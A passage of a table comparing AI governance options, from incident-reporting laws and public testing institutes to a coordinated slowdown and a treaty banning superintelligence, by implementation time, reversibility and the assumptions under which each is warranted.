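| Transparency and incident-reporting laws | About 3 years | Fairly easy | Governments may need binding rules by the early 2030s |
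| Expert public institutes for testing AI | 3–10 years | Easy to close, slow to rebuild | Transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years |
| Voluntary controls and outside auditors | About 4 months | Very easy, since companies can simply stop | Models are dangerous inside companies before release |
| A coordinated slowdown | Months by agreement, years by law | Very easy, which makes it hard to maintain | Danger is likely to arrive before other protections are ready |
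| A treaty banning superintelligence | 5 years or more | Possible, but a sudden end could start a race | Superintelligence could arrive by the mid-2030s and nobody can make it safe by then |
| No new rules | None | Easy, until a harm becomes permanent | Never; it assumes that people can correct mistakes in time |
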